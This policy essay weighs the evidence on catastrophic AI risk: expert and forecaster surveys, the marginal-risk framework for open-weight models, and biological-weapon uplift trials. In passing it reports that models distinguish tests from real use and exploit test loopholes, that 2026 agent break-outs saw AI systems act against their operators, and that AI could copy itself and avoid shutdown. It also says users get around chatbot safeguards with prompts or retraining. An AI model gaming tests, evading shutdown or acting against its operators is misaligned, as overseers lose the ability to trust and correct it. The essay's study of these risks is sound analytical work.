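*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by a human failure to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so evidently many respondents had no settled number in mind and produced one to fit the question.

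Wording affects the public's estimates even more. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in the institute's own report, people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An institute employee expected the format to affect experts less, which is plausible, but the institute had not run the same comparison on them.

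Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey led by Katja Grace and later regretted it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Grace defended the value of knowing what AI researchers believe. The survey is good evidence that some serious scientists worry about extinction, but poor evidence that the risk is 5%.

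Experts may use the same words to make different claims. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant called AI's dangerous capabilities a low-probability, high-impact risk, while another wrote that they were already causing "severe" harm. A summary that counted both as concerned would hide their disagreement about whether the harm has happened yet.

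### The dispute over extinction forecasts

Forecasters at least have to think for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor take their figures from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. They debated in teams and could earn money for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction from AI, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, about an eightfold gap.

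Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians suggest. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a fairly worried expert's estimate was at least a hundred times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, still treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes, but grants that the forecasts may be wrong.

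Narayanan and Kapoor's point that nothing similar has happened before is known as the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. For example, an insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. People who forecast extinction by AI have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but they can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

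They also object that no tested theory can replace the missing frequency data. For asteroids, physicists used data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. These rest on far shakier assumptions, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the machine.

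Their remaining objection is that a forecaster who never goes below 1% could escape detection almost indefinitely. This rests on a short calculation. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred can distinguish this exaggerator from a perfect forecaster. If ε is the 1% floor, the exaggerator's average penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule is on the order of ε², or one ten-thousandth. Chance variation in the scores is far larger, and averaging it out takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, which squares the errors, the penalty is on the order of ε³ and the number of forecasts needed rises to a trillion.

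The arithmetic is correct, but the test is inefficient. An examiner who suspects exaggeration can ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, because that would happen less than 5% of the time if the forecasts were accurate. The more serious problems are that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, and that nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it.

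The tournament's first results support Narayanan and Kapoor on that point. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasters who had done well on those questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had done badly, so short-range accuracy did not help show whose extinction forecasts to trust. But the results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. They had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts had given 8.6%.

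Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who find AI frightening are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so forecasters have a reason to avoid estimates near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a legislature, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

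In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argued that forecasters who state probabilities can be held to account later, and that numbers complement scenarios and other tools. Her defence of probabilities works better for questions that resolve within a few years than for extinction by 2100. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that neither side has solved. A forecast of extinction already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, so a legislator cannot use it to judge how much a particular restriction would help.

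### What forecasters said in 2026

The closest recent repeat of the tournament is a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered separately for a future in which AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. Their median answers were:

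| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts gave the 10% only for the case of rapid progress, so it isn't their overall forecast. It also isn't directly comparable with the 3% from 2022, which was for extinction and had no such condition. The less worried experts often expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before the toll reached a tenth of humanity.

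Survey participants also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. The superforecasters were therefore at least as worried as the experts about harm of this size. Critics who cite the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk as evidence that AI is harmless misrepresent their views.

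Even survey organisers can misread their own results. An earlier survey in the same series asked experts what share of the panel would later judge that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader objected. The two figures differ because a panellist who felt sure of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Public officials have trouble with such numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

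Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a legislature should not base a compulsory restriction on an estimate such as 3%. But an unreliable estimate may be too low as easily as too high, so their argument does not show that the risk is small. Their objections are also much weaker for smaller harms, because cyberattacks and terrorist attacks have happened often enough to provide at least a rough reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

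### Tests, incidents and "observable" risks

A laboratory test provides an observation rather than an opinion, but only about the system and conditions tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a model may pass and still be dangerous. People also read too much danger into test results. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This did not show that the models *would* help, as some readers concluded. Researchers can examine that separate claim by comparing novices with and without access to a model.

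Incidents show how terrorists use AI outside the laboratory. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* contends that many of the threats people expect from AI are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. The two accounts are compatible, because chatbots are now cheap and easy to use, so a group with the usual preferences would adopt them. Boko Haram's use of AI is not evidence that it can build a weapon of mass destruction.

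Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, wants policy to follow this kind of distinction. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he ranks risks by the evidence for them. He classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as "Level 1", or observable. Superintelligence with the wrong goals and AI that repeatedly improves itself are "Level 2", or speculative, and he lists their current impact as "none observed". He argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one, and that talk of extinction distracts governments from harms already under way.

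Sorting claims by evidence is sensible, but El Louadi applies the labels unevenly. His entry for job losses, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a projection. He also cites falling annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as a sign of diminishing returns, but models close to full marks have little left to gain. The sixty years are weak evidence because for nearly all of that time no machine could do any AI research. He wrote before the agent break-outs of 2026, which fall well short of superintelligence but show AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. The evidence therefore no longer supports a clean division between observed bias and purely imagined loss of control.

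Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, some of the money could go towards reducing present harms. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting him. If talk of extinction did distract from present harms, that would be a reason to talk about it less, but it wouldn't change how likely extinction is.

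### When a demand for evidence becomes a delay

In describing the evidence dilemma, Bengio and colleagues point out that acting too early can also do harm, because a government may entrench measures that do not work. Their report makes no policy recommendations, which helps explain why Kapoor helped write it and Narayanan advised on it alongside people who fear AI much more than they do. The contributors can agree on the dilemma while disagreeing about how to resolve it.

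Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who also worked on the report, thinks the demand for proof is often a way to put off regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he and two colleagues compare this demand to the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which called for more research while the harm continued. They add that AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems, and that a high standard of proof favours risks that are easy to measure. They propose fifteen goals for regulation that would produce evidence, for example by making developers document and report what they do.

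The comparison with tobacco fits some claims about AI better than others. Tobacco companies disputed a harm that epidemiologists had already measured, and no one has measured extinction by AI. But the comparison is fair when a company withholds its own model's results on hacking tests while complaining that the danger is unproven. A legislator can ask anyone who demands more evidence what result would be enough and who could obtain it, and can treat the demand as a refusal if they can answer neither question. The same questions are useful for advocates of restriction, some of whom could not name a finding that would reassure them.

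In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues argue that evidence should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, through tests before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outsiders who examine models. Although they start from the opposite position to Casper, their proposals overlap heavily with his. Both sets of proposals would let a government act on weak evidence when the action is to find out more, and would generally increase what the public knows. They give much less support for suppressing a paper, because suppression makes it harder for outsiders to check the danger.

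### Turning a warning into a claim that can fail

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper and several co-authors tried to make their warnings testable. They imagined that terrorists had already used AI to carry out a major attack, asked which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments had made it possible, and ended with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack will occur. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper counted an attack as major if it killed or seriously injured over 50 people, or did damage worth over $1 billion. These thresholds are similar to those in some AI laws. The forecasters' 62% applies to a different event, which had a damage threshold a hundred times higher and did not have to be caused by terrorists.

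A fixed threshold prevents people from arguing afterwards about whether an attack was major, but the predictions themselves can still be vague. Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. That excludes only closed models with good safeguards, and after an attack people will be tempted to describe any safeguards that failed as poor. The prediction would be more informative if someone rated each major model's safeguards now. Predictions about how the first attack will happen also cannot show that one is coming, because they will not be proved wrong if no attack occurs.

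Engineers have an older way of testing such claims. In 1975, American nuclear regulators published a study that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why this method does not transfer easily to AI. Engineers have to list in advance the ways a system can fail, which they can do fairly well for a reactor but not for an AI system that people use for almost anything. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

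One of the two methods they compare is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in a hospital's software, then a 40% chance of using it to get in, then a 10% chance of shutting the hospital down. The attack has a 2% chance of success. If a test shows that a new model raises the first figure to 90%, the total rises to 3.6%, and everybody can see which step changed and why. Experts still have to guess some of the inputs, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about subjective numbers still applies, though less strongly. But testers can check whether a model finds flaws, which is not possible for a single estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

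Such a model covers only the disasters that someone thought to include. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and then estimate probabilities and losses for them. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Such a price is still a judgement, but the insurer has to state its assumptions.

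None of these methods is likely to settle the dispute about extinction soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about it. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

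## Measure the risk that publication adds

**Marginal risk** is the risk a publication or release adds to what people could already do without it. It can be close to zero even when the danger is real and well documented. For example, if a library book explains how to make a poison, withholding a chatbot that gives the same explanation does little to keep the information from poisoners. Opponents of restriction use marginal risk as their main technical tool, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave it its standard form.

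The 25 authors include Narayanan and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, all of which have an interest in open software. Even so, their method counted against openness in two cases. They designed it for models with public weights, but a journal editor can apply it to a paper by asking what a competent reader could already find or work out.

### The six steps

The method comes from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to plan defences. An assessor works through six steps for each kind of misuse.

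1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, the people who would attempt it and the resources they have. A lone hacker and a government's hackers would use the same model quite differently.
2. Establish the existing risk. Swindlers sent convincing emails long before chatbots, and the assessor needs to know how often they succeeded.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services filter out many fraudulent messages, whoever or whatever wrote them, and some misuse is already a crime.
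4. Give evidence of added risk. The assessor shows what the release would let people do that the earlier tools did not, and whether it would get past the defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly criminals will adopt them.

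Under the fourth step, an assessor who compares an open release with a closed one has to find out how well the closed model's safeguards work in practice. People can often bypass those safeguards with prompts, and some companies let customers retrain their models in ways that weaken the safeguards.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that the framework gives assessors steps for reaching an evaluation but no exact criteria for it. Two members of a release committee could therefore agree on all six answers and still vote differently.

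### What the authors found in earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues chose seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and scored them against the six steps. Only one study completed all six.

| Misuse | Did the study show added risk? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails written for one victim | No | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Malware | No | Who the attackers are, and what they could do with closed models or the web |
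| Disinformation | No | The cost of spreading the material |
| Pandemic pathogens | No | A comparison with information already on the internet |
| Scams with cloned voices | Partly | A direct comparison with closed models |
| Fake sexual images of real adults | Partly | A comparison with Photoshop and similar tools |
| Sexual images of children | Yes | Nothing the framework requires |

The disinformation study shows why the missing steps matter. Musser calculated in 2023 that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But a propagandist also has to run fake accounts and keep moderators from closing them, and Kapoor and colleagues think that work probably costs far more than the writing. If writing were a tenth of the budget, a model that wrote everything for free would cut the budget by only a tenth.

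They also warn that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Four of the seven studies gave no evidence of added risk in the framework's sense, but that does not show that the added risk is small. Critics who cite the scores as proof that open models are safe have misread them.

Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff's study of sexual images of children was the one that passed. At the time of the study, less than 1% of the abuse images on the forums they examined were photorealistic and computer-generated. Most of the computer-generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model, and users had disabled its watermark. Such images can victimise abused children again, and they make it harder for the police to find real victims.

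Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework to two cases. In one, they found that open models add considerable risk of fake sexual images of adults. Such images existed before these models, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and the model may run on a laptop or even a phone. Despite this clear added risk, Kapoor and colleagues did not recommend restricting releases. They thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading, and recommended action against versions tailored for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

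In their other case, automated searching for software flaws, they judged the added risk low. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models to find flaws. As an illustration, the researchers gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 the same faulty code, and both spotted the flaw.

### A worked example with invented numbers

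Every number in this example is invented. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to shut down a hospital's network, and 4% succeed with the tools they already have. A company wants to publish the weights of a new model, and testers estimate that 6% would succeed with its help. The release would add 1,000 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 20 successful attacks a year.

The calculation assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a better tool may attract people who would not have tried before. If N₀ and p₀ are the number of attempts and the success rate without the release, and N₁ and p₁ are those with it, the release adds N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ attacks. If attempts rose to 1,500, the release would add 90 − 40 = 50 attacks. A laboratory test that measures only the success rate would miss more than half of that increase.

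Publication can also reduce the number of successful attacks by helping defenders. If hospitals used the new model to repair their software and cut attackers' success rate to 2%, the 1,500 attempts would produce 30 successful attacks, ten fewer than if the company had never published. The fifth step can therefore change whether the estimate shows publication raising or lowering the risk, as well as by how much.

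### The choice of baseline

The 4% in the example was for criminals who already had earlier open models. Suppose that with web search alone, 1% would succeed. Suppose also that a closed model on the market gives criminals an 8% chance of success if they get past its safeguards, that half of them do, and that the rest use the best open model they can find. With 1,000 attempts a year, the same release has three different marginal risks, depending on what criminals could already use.

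| What criminals have without the release | Success without it | Success with it | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 6% | 50 |
| Web search and earlier open models | 4% | 6% | 20 |
| All of these and closed models | 6% | 7% | 10 |

How much risk a release adds depends partly on another company's safeguards. In the last row, half of the criminals succeed 8% of the time whether or not the company releases its model. The release helps only the other half, whose success rate rises from 4% to 6%. If the closed model's maker improved its safeguards so that only one criminal in ten got past them, the release would add 18 attacks instead of 10.

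An opponent of the release will quote 50 and the company will quote 10, and both figures are correct. The last row is the right one for a decision about this release, because withholding the model would not take away the other tools. The first row shows how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, which matters to a legislature writing rules for a class of models. The framework leaves the choice of baseline to whoever does the assessment. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, quotes an earlier brief by some of the same authors, which defines marginal risk "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". A committee should therefore choose the baseline before anyone runs a test.

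Baselines also change over time. If a rival will publish an equally capable model four months later, the company's release adds 20 attacks a year for only four months, or about seven attacks. An assessor therefore needs to know how quickly other developers catch up.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

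These two models are a real example of marginal risk. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi's had been public for almost four weeks, and Kimi scored higher. Unless Ergo is unusually good at a particular dangerous task, an order to withhold it would have denied criminals very little.

Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at about four months on average since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks models can complete. It also estimated that open models were improving faster on this measure and would catch up in under a year if both trends continued. Epoch AI's finding that the gap had widened is a reason to doubt that projection.

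For hacking, the lag is longer than on Raschka's general index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared the best open model with earlier closed ones in October 2026 and found a lag of six to seven months. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July. An assessor should use the figure for the misuse in question, because an open model can nearly match closed ones in general but be well behind them at the dangerous task.

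Critics of restriction conclude from these numbers that withholding a model achieves little if an open one will match it within months. Advocates reply that hospitals can make many repairs in half a year. The critics' conclusion also assumes that the lag will stay short whatever governments do. It is short because several developers keep choosing to publish, and a rule that led them to stop would lengthen it. If each developer may cite the others' releases as proof that its own adds little risk, all of them can publish without any of them being responsible for the total risk.

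### Small additions that accumulate

Suppose a committee approves any release that raises the success rate of attacks by no more than a tenth of its current level. Ten releases could each pass and together multiply the rate by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, because each one raises the baseline for the next. In the hospital example, the rate would rise from 4% to 10.4%, so 1,000 attempts a year would lead to 104 successful attacks instead of 40.

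Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection in their fifth step, which requires the assessor to consider how defences will improve. If hospitals cut the success rate by a tenth after each release, ten releases would leave it at about 3.6%, slightly lower than at the start. But somebody has to check that the hospitals are keeping up, and the assessor of a single release has little reason to. The framework also permits, but doesn't require, hypothetical baselines, so a committee could compare every release with the tools available on one fixed date and limit the total increase. A committee that doesn't do this will probably never notice that the risk is accumulating.

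Evidence about one model also goes out of date when a better one appears. The low score for finding software flaws depended on the authors' stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Anthropic was restricting access to a model because of its skill at hacking. The authors did call their analysis preliminary and expected the risk to change with the models, which is why they want people to keep applying the framework.

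Repeating the assessment can inform decisions about the next model, but it can't undo an earlier release. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can later retrain the model or connect it to better tools. Whoever assesses an open release therefore has to estimate what people will be able to do with the model for years. Kapoor and colleagues list the inability to withdraw access among the five properties that distinguish open models, but they don't emphasize it in any of their six steps.

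### Where the framework does not reach

The framework works best for harms that are frequent enough to count. The only study that completed all six steps was about images already on forums, where researchers could count them. Catastrophes are too rare to study this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five groups a year try to start a pandemic, and that a release raises each group's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The release would add about one pandemic every 220 years, which is too few to detect in incident records. But if each pandemic killed a million people, the release would add 4,500 expected deaths a year. Evidence for the fourth step therefore has to come from experiments on parts of the task, such as trials that compare novices with and without a model.

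The framework that Kapoor and colleagues propose deals with misuse by people, so critics cannot cite it to show that open models add little risk of AI escaping human control. Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote, and they admit that the framework cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They ask researchers to study realistic threats, or else to argue why studying a speculative one yields evidence that applies more widely.

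They also say it is not a complete method for deciding on a release, since it has no way to weigh the benefits of publishing against the added risk. They describe the economic gains from open models as largely undocumented, so a legislator who demands measurements of the risk should also demand measurements of the benefits.

### How the US government has used the idea

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published it the following July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the report's method as a "marginal risk analysis", which assesses the risks of open weights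 in particular, not those of AI in general.

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while keeping the ability to respond, and accepting and promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It found too little evidence to show that restrictions were warranted or to rule them out permanently. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency also conceded that it had "relatively little insight" into future models. It thought the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of a model's abilities.

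The report's evidence was inconclusive in both directions, so it does not show that open models are safe, although people often cite it as if it did. Its advice against restriction must therefore rest on something else, presumably the view that those who want restrictions must justify them. That view is respectable, but it does not come from the marginal-risk analysis. Even under NTIA's recommendation, if monitoring reveals that a published model is dangerous, the government can restrict only the next one.

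Official policy since then has mostly left open weights unrestricted. An action plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulations", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. In July a senior official hinted at further action over Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

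The government then seemed unsure whether to include open models in its tests. In early August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the testing framework covered only closed models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials planned to include open models once they reached the frontier. By September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", in the words of Mozilla's chief technology officer. Some observers feared that the government would put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for allegedly training on the outputs of American models on a large scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had taken no such step over those allegations by mid-October, but describes bans on government purchases as part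 of the emerging response. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers in December to protect access to open models, partly because they lower costs.

The reported plan to test open models when they reach the frontier compares them with the wrong models. An open model that stayed four months behind the best closed one would never be tested, even if it were far better at hacking than any earlier open model and gave criminals their first chance to run a model that capable with the safeguards removed. A test of marginal risk would cover any open model that greatly outperforms existing open models at a specified dangerous task, however far it trails the closed ones.

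## Weigh the trials on biological and chemical weapons

Advocates of restricting AI releases cite biological weapons more often than any other threat, and researchers have studied that threat most closely. Chemical weapons have received much less attention. The researchers' main tool is the **uplift trial**, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. A good trial supplies the evidence of added risk that the marginal-risk framework requires. Because no trial lets anybody make a weapon, researchers measure something safer, such as the quality of a written plan or success at a stand-in laboratory task, and the reader has to judge how far the result applies to a real attack.

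### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

The debate began with a classroom exercise at MIT, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students with no scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and offered advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". But no group of students attempted the task without a chatbot, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had helped.

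Critics answered that the information was already public, and Kapoor and colleagues faulted the research on pandemics for lacking a comparison with the internet. Critics also argued that a weapon takes difficult laboratory work as well as information. Researchers can test the first objection fairly cheaply by comparing a group that has the internet with a group that has both the internet and a model. Two organisations published such trials in January 2024.

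*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND trial in which twelve teams of three researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams used only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9. The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No team wrote a plan good enough to carry out.

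The trial's main weakness is its small size. It compared four teams with eight, and the skills of individual members mattered more than the chatbots did. One chatbot also refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so their results are weak evidence about a model with its refusals removed.

An extra team with long experience of chatbots, including ways around their safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success on the biological side mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the chatbot. This finding should matter more to a journal editor than to a release committee. However, it comes from a single team, and that team's plan did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

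The second trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five research questions about stages of making a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

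Neither gain was statistically significant, but only because OpenAI had corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Researchers make this correction because someone who runs twenty tests on a useless model should expect about one of them to look significant by luck. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that this was the core of the criticism the study received. The correction is standard practice, and OpenAI did not hide the effect, since it reported it itself. But the footnote supports the critics' best point, which is that someone testing for a dangerous ability should worry more about missing it than about the false alarms that standard methods guard against.

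Walsh also objected to how both organisations summarised their work. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but its researchers had only compared plans. OpenAI wrote about uplift in "biological threat creation" after measuring how well people found information. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023.

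### Stronger results on paper, 2025 and 2026

The next round of tests produced larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon with and without its new models. People with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well, according to a survey of past trials by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift notable and say that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

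Each group had only eight to ten people, and the survey lists no significance test. It also lists a separate Anthropic trial from 2025, in which eight people worked in a real laboratory and the company found no evidence of uplift. This evidence would be weak support for a law, but it was a reasonable basis for a company to put extra safeguards on its own product, which it could still sell. OpenAI was also moving toward extra safeguards, and told reporters in June 2025 that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk category for biology, according to Fortune (2025).

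Researchers also began to test the models directly. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. No novices took part, so the test measures how well a model answers questions, not what an untrained user could do with the answers.

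RAND had reported no effect in 2024, but Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, used examples to argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. The two conclusions don't contradict each other, since the models had changed. However, examples of good advice have the same weakness as the MIT exercise.

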